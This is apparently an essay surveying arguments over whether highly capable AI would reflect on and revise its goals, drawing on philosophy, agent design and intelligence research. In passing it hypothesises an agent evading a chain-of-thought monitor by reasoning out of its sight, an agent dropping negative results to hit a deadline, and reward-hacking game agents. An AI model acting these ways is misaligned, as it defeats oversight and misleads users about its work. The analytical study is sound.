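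VCM also wrote that, on their interpretation, the orthogonality thesis means that one cannot even *consider* whether a world with more pleasure is better. Häggström thinks a superintelligence could consider this, and so do Müller and Cannon. The two sides therefore agree that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but disagree about whether reflecting would change anything.

### Whether a rational agent has to keep its goal

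Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) criticize the goal-integrity argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent can abandon its final goal without being instrumentally irrational. They distinguish means-rationality, choosing suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom and Omohundro rely on means-rationality, which requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting the means to any of its goals.

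In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic simplified an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops painting, which isn't irrational. The critic replied that her mistake came earlier, when she decided not to press the button even though she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it.

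Another participant expressed the disagreement as two ways of scoring the future. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, and let Vₜ be the goal the agent has at that time, written as a function that scores states. An agent deciding at time 0 could maximise the expected value of either

Σ V₀(*s*ₜ) or Σ Vₜ(*s*ₜ).

An agent using the left-hand formula judges the whole future by its present goal, while one using the right-hand formula judges each moment by the goal it will have then. Suppose an agent can make ten paperclips a day for two days, or make ten paperclips on the first day and then change its goal and make ten cakes on the second. Under the left-hand formula, keeping the goal scores 20 and changing it scores 10. Both plans score 20 under the right-hand formula, and an agent using it would score even higher by giving itself a trivially easy goal.

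Southan denied that his argument relies on either formula. He agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claimed only that abandoning it isn't instrumentally irrational. The critics seem to have the better argument about Häggström's paperclip maximiser, which is assumed to care about the total number of paperclips, including those in a future where it has stopped caring about them. But Southan and his colleagues are right to ask for that assumption to be justified, because an agent that cares about a goal only while it has that goal would have no reason to protect it.

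### Kant and the possibility that reasoning changes motives

Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might rescue the argument they criticise. One is relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other. If relativism were true, reflection on goals would be impossible because there would be nothing to find out. Häggström objects that people can have meaningful discussions about ethics without believing in objective moral truths. He is sceptical of such truths himself, yet he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. If he is right, an AI could evaluate its goals even if there are no objective moral truths.

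The other assumption is that an AI might have moral insight but no motivation to act on it. This conflicts with Immanuel Kant's view, as Müller and Cannon describe it, that a more rational being has better insight into what is moral and is also better motivated to do it. Hume denied this. The dispute is partly about whether there is more to practical rationality than finding means to one's ends. If there isn't, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, it isn't irrational for someone to refuse to act morally when doing so doesn't serve their ends.

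Kant's view is relevant to a superhuman mathematician because one of his tests for moral action closely resembles a consistency check. He asks whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle. If everyone made false promises whenever it suited them, nobody would believe promises, and making a false promise would no longer work. A system that was good at finding contradictions might be good at applying this test. But to test its own conduct, it would have to know which principle it was acting on. Without goal knowledge, it could apply the test to other people's principles and still be unable to apply it correctly to its own.

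Häggström concedes that Kant's side could be right. A superintelligence would have to act morally if three contested claims were all true in the right form:

- *moral realism*, that there are objective moral truths;
- *moral cognitivism*, in the sense that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them;
- *moral internalism*, that any sufficiently intelligent agent who knows them must act on them.

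He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but admits that it would defeat most of his reasoning about the paperclip maximiser. He also admits that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular. He had said that a machine that adopted a worthier goal could never have been a true paperclip maximiser, but this assumes that a stable final goal of making paperclips is possible, which the Tall Order would undermine.

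Following a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, Häggström imagines an AI's goal moving through the space of possible goals as the AI revises it. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but it settles on the one goal that morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. It might also settle on one of a moderate number of goals, or never settle.

Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), thinks Häggström concedes too much. The claims that Häggström concedes might be true are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards moral internalism. Dung considers a strong form of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. An *amoralist* might be a professor who writes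 excellent ethics papers but feels no motivation to behave morally. A strong internalist can accept that this professor exists, while denying that the professor's statements express genuine moral judgements. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, the internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong. So internalism would affect how we describe the superintelligence's statements without giving us a reason to expect it to behave differently.

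Dung also discusses a claim by the philosopher Peter Railton that is more empirical than Kant's. Railton cites evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths to suggest that people learn to respond to moral considerations and to other features of the world together. If so, removing an AI's moral ability might seriously damage its general intelligence. Dung replies that a superintelligence could be the best moral reasoner in the world and still not want to do what it judged to be right. This is a good reply to the worry about motivation, but it doesn't address whether an AI that lacked the *ability* to evaluate goals would reason worse about other things too, as Railton's claim suggests it might.

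Dung draws evidence from existing reinforcement learning systems. Developers can train a system to do well on more or less any reward function, including the score in a video game, and some systems have learned to move in circles collecting rewards instead of playing the game as intended. He concludes that the reward function, which he treats as fixing the system's final goal, is independent of the system's skill. The key-collecting experiment complicates this, because that agent learned a goal its reward function didn't describe. In both kinds of case, though, competent systems have goals that nobody would choose on reflection. We can't tell from either whether a much more capable system could reflect on its goals.

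### Systems that are superhuman only at reasoning

Häggström's appeal to Bostrom's definition is enough for his purpose, since he is defending an argument about superintelligence. But nothing in his reply rules out a system that is superhuman only at mathematics and logic and worse than a child at thinking about its goals. Dung doesn't settle this case either, because he accepts Müller and Cannon's reasons for expecting a superintelligence to be able to reconsider its goals.

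The frames argument applies to more limited systems too, but how strongly depends on what their work requires. A program that only proves given lemmas might abandon failing approaches without considering anything outside mathematics. A program that chooses its own research problems needs a wider frame, but it could still judge their importance by a fixed standard, such as how many other theorems would follow from a result.

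Müller and Cannon suggest that superhuman skill at reaching goals in the world would seem to require an understanding of agents, intentions and ethical reflection, though they don't claim that a purely instrumental superintelligence is impossible. A system that had to predict people would need to model how they reconsider their goals, and it would then apply the same model to itself unless some special obstacle stopped it. A system that only proved theorems would have no such model.

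## The view that capable agents will come to reflect on their goals

People who hold a middle position accept that an AI could reason superbly without reflecting on its goals, but predict that the AI systems people want to build will do both. Developers mostly want agents, meaning systems that carry out long jobs with little supervision, such as running a research project or maintaining a company's software. Proponents think an AI good enough at such jobs will start to reason about its own goals because doing so helps with the work. This is a prediction about what development tends to produce, so the mere possibility of a mind that reasons brilliantly and never reflects wouldn't refute it.

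Suppose a user asks an agent built on a language model to find which of ten changes makes a program run faster. The agent spends an hour repairing a broken timing script, then checks why it was doing that. It needed the script to time the program, and the timings to compare the changes, as the user had asked. On this view, training encourages this habit, because an agent that loses track of a subtask's purpose wastes time on useless work.

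An agent that can trace its subtasks back to the user's request could use the same reasoning to ask why it does what the user asks. Usually it will stop at the request and hand over its results. But the request is only labelled as its top goal, and a capable agent could notice that it would have pursued a different request just as willingly. What it pursues in general depends on its training, and neither the agent nor its developers know exactly what that is.

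An agent that didn't want to change its goals could still gain from reflecting on them, because goals learned in training are imprecise. "Follow instructions" could mean doing what the words say, what the user would want after thinking it over, or what the developer would approve of. These readings lead to the same actions in everyday work but to different ones in unusual situations, where an agent that is unclear about its goal may pursue it badly.

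Clarifying a goal can turn into revising it. If training has already made the agent favour one reading of the goal, the agent can gain goal knowledge by discovering which one. But if training left the reading open, the agent has to choose. Someone who has promised to "look after" an elderly neighbour faces a similar choice when the neighbour refuses to see a doctor. Choosing a reading is close to goal evaluation, even if the agent never asks whether its goal is worth having.

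Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, studied part of this movement up the chain, which they call stepping back. When a task proves much harder than expected, a sensible agent moves up a level and looks for another way to serve the same purpose. If everything at that level fails too, it moves up again, and after enough failures it could reach its top-level goals. A scientist whose experiments keep failing may first doubt the method and eventually the choice of career. Lucassen and colleagues treat stepping back and unstable preferences as two risk factors. They developed preliminary tests and ran them on models from the time of GPT-4, which are now old. The tests looked at whether a model handles a hierarchy of goals sensibly, so they can't show whether it would go on to question the goals at the top.

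### Instructions that conflict

Conflicting instructions are a common reason for an agent to consider the goals behind them. Suppose a research agent has 24 hours to run ten experiments and write a report. It is told to meet the deadline and to report all negative results, meaning experiments in which the thing it tried made no difference. Each experiment takes two hours and each write-up takes half an hour, so the job needs 25 hours.

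The agent needs only its instructions and some arithmetic to see the problem. It then looks for a plan that satisfies both instructions. If six of the results are negative, it could save two hours by putting them in a table at ten minutes each. A scheduling program could do this much without representing any goals of its own.

Then one experiment crashes at the end of its run. Repeating it brings the total back to 25 hours, and the agent can no longer follow all its instructions. It could ask the user which instruction matters more, or predict the answer if the user is asleep. Predicting the answer requires a model of the user's goals, but not necessarily of the agent's own. A trained habit of putting honesty before punctuality would also resolve the conflict.

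The agent has to represent its own goals when it hands over the work. Like many agents, it can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so it writes a note for the session that will finish the job. If the note only lists the remaining chores, the next session will face the same conflict and may drop two negative results to finish on time. The agent has to explain in the note that it is trying to give a complete account of all ten experiments, even if the account is late. To write that, it must represent this aim as something a later session could fail to achieve.

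The agent's representation of its goals could be wrong. If training rewarded reports that looked complete, the agent may be disposed to leave out results whose absence nobody will notice, and its note about those goals would then be inaccurate.

The agent ranks the two instructions, both of which are instrumental goals, by what the report is for. It never has to ask whether honest reporting is worthwhile or whether anyone should do this research. Evaluating its goals becomes harder to avoid if the conflict is between its highest goals. Suppose the user asks the agent to hide a negative result so that a useless medicine looks effective. An agent trained to be both obliging and honest might have no higher goal that settles the question. Müller and Cannon point out that people start to reflect in this kind of case. But training might also have made one of the two goals reliably stronger, and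 then the agent could act on it without deliberating.

### Long projects and memory

An agent that works for months will face choices that nobody anticipated. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue, Gillen and mattmacdermott discuss an AI that can complete a six-month machine learning research project. They disagree about whether its planning would stay within the research.

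mattmacdermott thinks it might. The AI could learn to combine habits it picked up from human researchers, and so plan very well in its own field without searching everything it knows for useful strategies. It might know how to break into a server to get more computing power and never treat this knowledge as relevant to its project. He points out that language models can often retrieve a fact in only one direction. A model may name Tom Cruise's mother when asked, yet fail to name her son when given her name. By the same reasoning, a model could know a great deal about the goals of AI systems without applying any of it to itself.

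Gillen replies that research constantly requires an agent to notice that it lacks some knowledge, obtain it and plan with it. He argues that an agent that has practised this in thousands of settings will have learned a general method that works whatever kind of knowledge is missing. He claims that any really novel six-month project has more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than finding extra computing power would. mattmacdermott says he can't refute this, but then questions how general the learned method would be.

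The dialogue is about seeking computing power, but Gillen's argument extends to goals. If the agent lacks a clear idea of what the project is supposed to achieve, the same general method should lead it to look for one. The argument gets stronger as the research becomes more novel, but it is weak for a system that spends a few minutes on each problem and then starts afresh.

Memory adds to the pressure because it allows a rare thought to have lasting effects. Suppose an agent reasons about its top-level goals in only one session out of 10,000. Over 10,000 independent sessions, the chance that it does so at least once is

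1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

Without memory, an agent's thoughts about its goals disappear when the session ends. An agent that keeps notes could save its conclusions and build on them in later sessions. In a fictional scenario that Westover and Khandelwal helped to write, an agent's growing memory keeps pushing it outside the conditions of its training, so its developers have to correct it repeatedly. Memory makes an agent more likely to have settled opinions about its goals, but those opinions may be mistaken, because memory preserves false conclusions as easily as true ones.

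### Building a successor

An agent has an especially direct reason to think about its own goals when it considers building a more capable AI or becoming one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that an AI in this position would have the same reasons as humans to fear a more capable system.

He imagines an AI, AI1, that was rewarded in training for making paperclips. It made them by bending metal, and it came to value bending metal into paperclip shapes for its own sake. AI1 now trains a successor, AI2, with the same rewards. AI2 discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. AI2 does better on the training objective, but it is a disaster for AI1's own goal because it will use up the metal that AI1 wants to bend. To foresee this, AI1 must ask whether AI2 would share its goals.

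If AI1 wrongly believed that its goal was to make paperclips, it would see nothing wrong with AI2 and would help to defeat its actual goal. The key-collecting agent might have made a similar mistake by believing that it was trying to open boxes.

Salib distinguishes between an AI's ability to improve itself, to recognise the risk in doing so, and to align the improved system, which means making sure it has the right goals. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest. It requires an AI to understand that it is an agent with specific goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement requires this understanding as well as expert knowledge of machine learning, since an agent unaware of its goals wouldn't know what counts as an improvement. If Salib is right, any AI that can improve itself on purpose already knows something about its goals.

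He supports this ranking by observing that most people can follow the argument about risk, while very few can advance the state of the art in AI. He adds that GPT-4 could explain the argument too, including how it applies when one AI builds another. This is weak evidence about whether a model knows its own goals, because a model can explain an argument about agents in general without applying it to itself.

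To recognise the risk, AI1 only has to know that it has goals and that AI2's could differ, but to make sure that AI2 shares its goals, it has to know in detail what they are. Salib notes that goals learned in training are spread across billions of parameters in a form that nobody can yet read, so AI1 would have a strong reason to study its goals and might still fail to understand them. It would not need to ask whether a goal such as bending metal is worthwhile.

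In a footnote, Salib makes an exception for narrow systems that aren't aware of their own situation but that people might use to improve AI. He considers this a serious danger but doesn't count it as self-improvement. The exception matters because such a system could be superhuman at AI research while people decide what counts as an improvement. The pressure to reflect on goals when choosing a successor applies to agents that choose for their own purposes, and an AI that only raises a score somebody else picked may never face it.

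### Reasons to doubt the prediction

One reason to doubt this view is that developers train agents to complete the tasks users give them. An agent that abandons its task halfway through gets a low score, so training discourages it from changing its goals and, indirectly, from thinking about changing them. But this pressure weakens as agents improve, because an agent that abandons one task in a million is corrected far less often than one that abandons one in ten. Training may therefore reduce the tendency only about as far as the training tasks require, and an agent could meet stronger reasons to reconsider its goals once people start using it. Training also rewards agents for working out what vague instructions mean, which takes much the same skill as reflecting on goals.

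Developers could also put software around the model that reads its chain of thought and interrupts whenever the model starts reasoning about its own top-level goals. This might work for a long time. It could fail because of bugs or because somebody reduces the checking to save money, and a capable agent that knew about the monitor might do some of its reasoning where the monitor couldn't read it. If the model has persistent memory, a single failure could be enough, because it could remember what it concluded. The model would also still be able to reflect, since the monitor only interrupts reflection when it occurs.

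Another objection is that language models may not have stable goals to reflect on. Today's models readily take up whatever goal the user suggests, and a model that examined itself might conclude that it has no deeper goal and carry on as before. Defenders of the prediction reply that customers want agents that stick to a goal for weeks, so developers will keep training for persistence. They add that a model without lasting goals might acquire one if a user told it to pursue something to the best of its ability, because it may realise that it should make sure its later sessions pursue the same thing. Their reply depends on developers continuing to build persistent agents, which some kinds of superhuman reasoning may not require.

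An agent can have good reason to find out what its top-level goal is, as AI1 does. The remaining objection is the goal-integrity argument, according to which an agent has no reason to question that goal, but this argument is about replacing the goal rather than finding out what it is.

An agent may also understand a goal without being able to give it up. People who learn exactly why evolution made them thirsty are still just as thirsty. Training might make a model's tendency to follow instructions just as firm, so that no amount of reasoning about the tendency would remove it. Hunger strikers complicate the comparison, because some of them act on a political goal until they die. A few people have even refused water for another goal, though they were still thirsty. In people, at least, reflection can change which goal they act on without removing the competing one.

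### Training a model not to reflect

If the work itself leads agents to reflect, developers could try to suppress that reflection. One commenter on *Context-dependent consequentialism* guessed that mattmacdermott's full position would be that an intelligence that doesn't reflect very much is reasonably simple to produce. On this view, developers would give a model many examples of reasoning that avoids reflection even where reflection would obviously be useful. With some effort, they could suppress reflection at a "small-ish capability penalty" and make the model much safer.

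Another participant suggested blocking reflection only on the agent's higher-level plans. The agent could reconsider its methods as often as it liked, but never its plans above a certain level. People sometimes manage this. For example, an accountant who worked for the Nazis for decades might have avoided questioning that work by thinking only about accounting.

A critic in the same discussion doubted that such an agent could do difficult work, because difficult work involves failing and then rethinking one's strategy. The block would have to hold even after the agent had spent six months on a seemingly impossible problem and the block was hindering a solution. The critic accepted that such a block is possible but thought developers would need to understand the model's internals deeply to build one, and couldn't rely on ordinary training.

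Gillen gives an example of how a gap that training leaves in an AI's thinking might close. Suppose developers train an AI to do research in the style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, using GPT-4 to score how Schmidhuber-like its ideas are. After six months of reading other people's work, the AI might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas and try to correct this, for example by asking others how they come up with theirs. An agent that never thought about its own goals could notice that gap in the same way. Gillen adds that the style would be much more likely to last if the AI had it as a goal, so an agent that *wanted* not to reflect might be more stable than one that did so out of habit. But such an agent would already have a goal about its own thinking, and it would need a way to recognise the thoughts it was trying to avoid.

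Nobody in this discussion measured the penalty. "Small-ish" is one participant's guess at what another would say, and the critic's claim that the penalty would be large rests on an argument about what hard problems require. A blog post also called *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* proposes testing how hard it is to stop advanced AIs from thinking "forbidden thoughts" that their task rewards, and treats the difficulty as an open question. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* also gives a reason to expect a substantial penalty: an AI would probably use much of the same machinery to discover a problem with its goals as it uses to do its work.

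How much ability an AI would lose by not reflecting on its goals probably depends on the task. A system that proves the lemmas people give it never needs to think about its goals, so it might lose almost nothing. A system that runs its own research programme would lose more, and the loss should grow with the length and novelty of the project. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with examples of avoiding reflection and one without, and comparing them on projects of increasing length.

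Even a cheap success might only hide the ability to reflect, and a different prompt or a little more training could bring it back.

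## Whether intelligence is one ability or several

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether human intelligence is one ability or several. They rely on two kinds of evidence. Correlations show whether people who do well on one test also tend to do well on others. Dissociations are cases in which someone loses one ability but keeps another, usually because of brain damage.

Two abilities can correlate strongly across many people and still dissociate, meaning that a person can lose one and keep the other. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, for example, but someone who breaks an arm can still walk.

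### How factor analysis works

Suppose thousands of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and memory for faces, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.6, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Faces | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a family of methods for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for such a table. The simplest relative of these methods, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted total of the scores that varies most from person to person. The three tests are interchangeable here, so the total weights them equally. If each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, there are 3 units of variance to explain. The first component accounts for

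1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2

units, which is 73%. The other two components account for 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 units each. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for one unit, or 33%. (A stricter method that models only what the tests have in common would give the general factor 60%, so percentages from different methods aren't quite comparable.)

Suppose one of these people has a stroke that destroys her memory for faces but leaves her vocabulary and arithmetic unchanged. Her new score is one among thousands and barely changes the table, so the first component still accounts for about 73% of the variance. Nobody could have told from the healthy people's scores whether such an injury was possible.

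A large general factor also needn't correspond to any single thing in the mind. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes an old alternative, the sampling model, in which tests correlate because any two share some basic processes. For example, each of the three scores could be the sum of ten independent processes, with each pair of tests sharing five that the third doesn't use. Every pair would then correlate at 0.5, and the first component would account for two thirds of the variance, although no process contributes to all three tests.

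### The general factor in people

Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, and he proposed a single general intelligence, *g*, to explain the correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores. Test batteries that different researchers built independently produce versions of *g* that correlate with each other at more than 0.95, so *g* is a very reliable statistical regularity. Krakauer distinguishes this psychometric *g* from psychological *g*, a real capacity that would cause the correlations. The existence of psychological *g* is much more controversial.

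One reason for caution about treating intelligence as a single ability is that general factors also appear elsewhere. According to *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis*, they account for 41–64% of the variance in measures of cognitive ability and 40–50% in measures of personality, yet few people would conclude that personality is a single thing. *What Can We Learn from "Not Much More than g"?* also points out that when all the tests correlate positively with one another, every test must correlate positively with the first component, so this second pattern is no extra evidence for *g*.

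Most psychologists who build intelligence tests now use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and processing speed below it, and narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from one influential version and puts the number of narrow ones at over 80. The broad abilities include short-term memory, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, smell, and touch, but none of them is self-monitoring or reflection on goals.

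The evidence for *g* therefore doesn't bear directly on either. Factor analysis can only find structure among the tests people took, and these batteries contain no test of whether people know their own goals. If psychologists added one, it would probably correlate with the rest. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, observe that cognitive processes are rarely independent of *g*. But that correlation would only show that good reasoners tend to know their goals better, not that they need this knowledge to reason.

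### Stanovich's reflective mind

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued for decades that intelligence tests leave out an important part of good thinking. *"Dysrationalia" Among University Students* describes his theory, which divides the mind into three parts. A well-known puzzle shows how they differ. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

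Most people immediately think of 10 cents. The *autonomous mind*, which is fast and automatic, supplies this answer. The answer is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Working out the right answer, 5 cents, takes the *algorithmic mind*, the capacity for deliberate calculation that intelligence tests mostly measure. But people use that capacity only if they stop to doubt their first answer, and whether they do depends on the *reflective mind*, which includes habits such as open-mindedness and a willingness to think again.

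If the algorithmic and reflective minds are distinct, intelligence should predict performance on puzzles like this fairly poorly. *Heuristics and biases* gives correlations of 0.20 to 0.45 between intelligence and single tasks of this type. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance two measures have in common, here between 4% and 20%.

The correlation is much higher for a full test of rational thinking. Stanovich and his colleagues published one, the CART, with their book *The Rationality Quotient*. *Book Review*, a scathing review of that book, highlights a correlation of 0.695 between the CART and a short set of ordinary verbal tests. The two therefore share about 48% of their variance, which is a lot given that the CART is supposed to measure something intelligence tests miss.

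The low and high figures are compatible, because a single puzzle is a noisy measure and a long test averages out much of the noise. Suppose a test has 20 tasks, each correlating at 0.3 with intelligence and at 0.15 with every other task. The total score then correlates with intelligence at

(20 × 0.3) / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.15) ≈ 0.68.

Low correlations for single tasks are weak evidence that rationality is separate from intelligence. *Overemphasized "g"* argues that measures of cognitive bias must be reliable and correlate well with each other before psychologists accept rationality as a distinct ability. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, add that most rationality tests, like tests of fluid reasoning, give people problems they haven't seen before. But even with a correlation of 0.7 between rationality and intelligence, many people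 could calculate well and rarely check their first answer.

In these experiments, the reflective mind has little to do with reflecting on goals, since doubting the answer "10 cents" is a way of monitoring one's own reasoning. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, from Stanovich's group, defines actions as instrumentally rational if they are the best means to a person's goals. It acknowledges broader ideas of rationality, but this definition takes the goals as given. Many of the wrong answers also don't come from a lack of ability. People who answer "10 cents" can usually do the arithmetic when told to check, so they resemble a system that could reflect but doesn't.

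### Patient EVR

Psychologists study patients with brain damage to learn what remains when someone loses an ability, which correlations among healthy people can't show. One of the most famous patients is a man known as EVR, whom Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. He was a successful accountant, happily married with two children and, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, a leader in his community. Surgery to remove a large tumour then left him with damage to the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes, just above the eyes.

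Afterwards his intelligence and memory were still above average, and he did very well on many neuropsychological tests. But *Executive function in high-functioning autism* recounts that he drifted through several jobs, divorced twice in two years, and went bankrupt after starting a risky business with a disreputable partner. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more, as he discussed the seating plan and menu of each one. His test results were so good that people thought he was faking his difficulties.

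Other patients, like EVR, have normal test scores but disastrous everyday conduct, a combination clinicians call the frontal paradox. *Neurobehavioral Abnormalities Associated with Executive Dysfunction after Traumatic Brain Injury* describes people with normal intelligence, memory and speech who keep repeating the same mistakes.

These patients show that people can reason well on tests without being able to run their lives. The descriptions don't support the further claim that EVR had lost the ability to reflect on his goals. When he spent two hours comparing restaurants, he presumably knew that he wanted dinner. He may also have been able to say what he wanted from his marriage or career, and even to ask whether it was worth wanting, without being able to use the answers to make sensible decisions.

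Experiments on patients with similar damage suggest another explanation. In a gambling task, players choose cards from several decks, some of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. The patients kept choosing these decks. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* lists three possible reasons: the patients might be too sensitive to reward, not sensitive enough to punishment, or insensitive to future consequences of either kind. When researchers reversed the order, so that punishment came immediately and reward later, healthy players learned to choose the decks that were better in the long run, but the patients still preferred the worse ones. This result best fits the third explanation, and insensitivity to the future is a problem with pursuing goals rather than with knowing or evaluating them.

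Other accounts emphasise a change in what such patients care about. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century patient who survived an iron rod through his skull, seemed to lose his concern for other people's feelings and for his commitments. But an agent whose goals have changed may be just as able to examine the new ones. Neither Gage nor EVR is good evidence that people can lose the ability to reflect on their goals and still be able to reason, though EVR's case comes closer to showing this than any experiment on self-monitoring.

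### Losing self-monitoring and keeping the skill

The evidence that self-monitoring can vary independently of performance is better, because researchers have measured both in the same people. Suppose two people each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly, and both say on average that they are 75% confident. The first is usually more confident when she is right, while the second's confidence is unrelated to whether he is right. Only the first can tell which of her answers to trust, even though they perform equally well.

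*Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* reports that patients with damage near the front of the frontal lobes matched healthy people in accuracy and average confidence on a test of visual perception, but their confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right. Patients with damage to the temporal lobes didn't have this problem. The frontal patients judged their own answers normally on a memory test, so even self-monitoring seems to be more than one ability.

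In their review *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, Fleming and Dolan (2012) also conclude that the accuracy of people's self-judgements is separable from their performance. They suggest that judging an answer after giving it and predicting how well one will do depend on different parts of the frontal lobes.

Researchers can also make deliberate lesions in monkeys, avoiding the untidy damage that strokes and tumours cause. In *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, damage to an upper area of the frontal lobes made the animals worse at judging their own memory without significantly impairing memory itself. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the region that EVR lost, didn't impair these judgements. This hints that EVR's kind of problem and poor self-monitoring are distinct, but the experiment involved only about a dozen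 monkeys in three groups. In one of the two memory tasks, the difference in accuracy between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061), so the groups may have differed in memory as well.

These studies all concern self-monitoring rather than goals. They also use tasks in which each answer takes a few seconds, such as judging an image or recognising an item. In a long proof, an unnoticed early error ruins everything after it. Someone with poor self-monitoring could therefore perform normally on these tests but be unable to do mathematics.

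Clean dissociations are also less common than the famous cases suggest. According to *Cognition disconnected*, researchers who map brain damage to lost abilities often find that supposedly distinct abilities depend on overlapping areas. This may be because many tasks draw on the same general-purpose systems. If goal reflection depends on such a system, damage severe enough to remove that ability would also harm reasoning.

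### A general factor in language models

Researchers have begun to apply factor analysis to AI, with language models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in place of tests. They nearly always find a large general factor.

The most recent example, *AGC-Bench* (2026), tested 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance, and 76.8% after controlling for fluid reasoning. The researchers conclude that this creativity factor isn't just reasoning ability. That seems right, but controlling for one measure of reasoning doesn't remove everything else that makes some models better than others, such as their size or when they were trained.

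Krakauer found an even larger factor in general benchmarks. He had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Much of this was progress over time, since later models did better than early ones on all five. When he subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, the first component's share fell to 77%.

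Krakauer argues that the general factor is now weakening as models specialise. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. But the last figure comes from only four models, and he says there is too little data to confirm a second factor. When he instead added the models one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in the analysis, the first component never accounted for less than 90% of the variance.

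Krakauer also finds that, after removing the general factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation. The average proves little, because removing the first component from five equally correlated tests always leaves correlations of exactly −1/4 (−1/2 in the three-test example). The exceptions are more informative, because they suggest two narrower groups of abilities beneath the general one. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate at +0.59, and school arithmetic and coding at +0.53.

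Other analyses with more models or different benchmarks give similar results. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but that up to three factors each explain more variance than would be expected in random data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explains 75% of the variance. It criticises the benchmarks because many seem to measure the same thing, and proposes tests of more basic abilities instead.

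Older studies conflict less than they seem to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. A later analysis found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance. In the 2023 analysis, comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, and correlated factors can have a general factor above them, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy.

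None of this shows that a language model has a single ability behind all its performance. Models train on much of the same text, and their developers try to make each release better than the last on well-known benchmarks. If a company separately improved its model's coding, mathematics and general knowledge for every release, scores in the three areas would correlate strongly even if the skills had nothing in common. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and claims that a general factor in language models shares no causes with human *g*. It presents this as a theorem but lists possible causes, such as correlations in the training data, without proving that they are the only ones.

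Krakauer's five benchmarks contain nothing about a model's own goals. If developers don't train models to reflect on their goals, models could stay bad at it while all their benchmark scores rise, and no factor analysis of those scores would reveal the weakness.

### Two frameworks for measuring general intelligence

Two recent frameworks try to cover all of human cognition, so one might expect them to include goal reflection. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll tradition and scores AI systems on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

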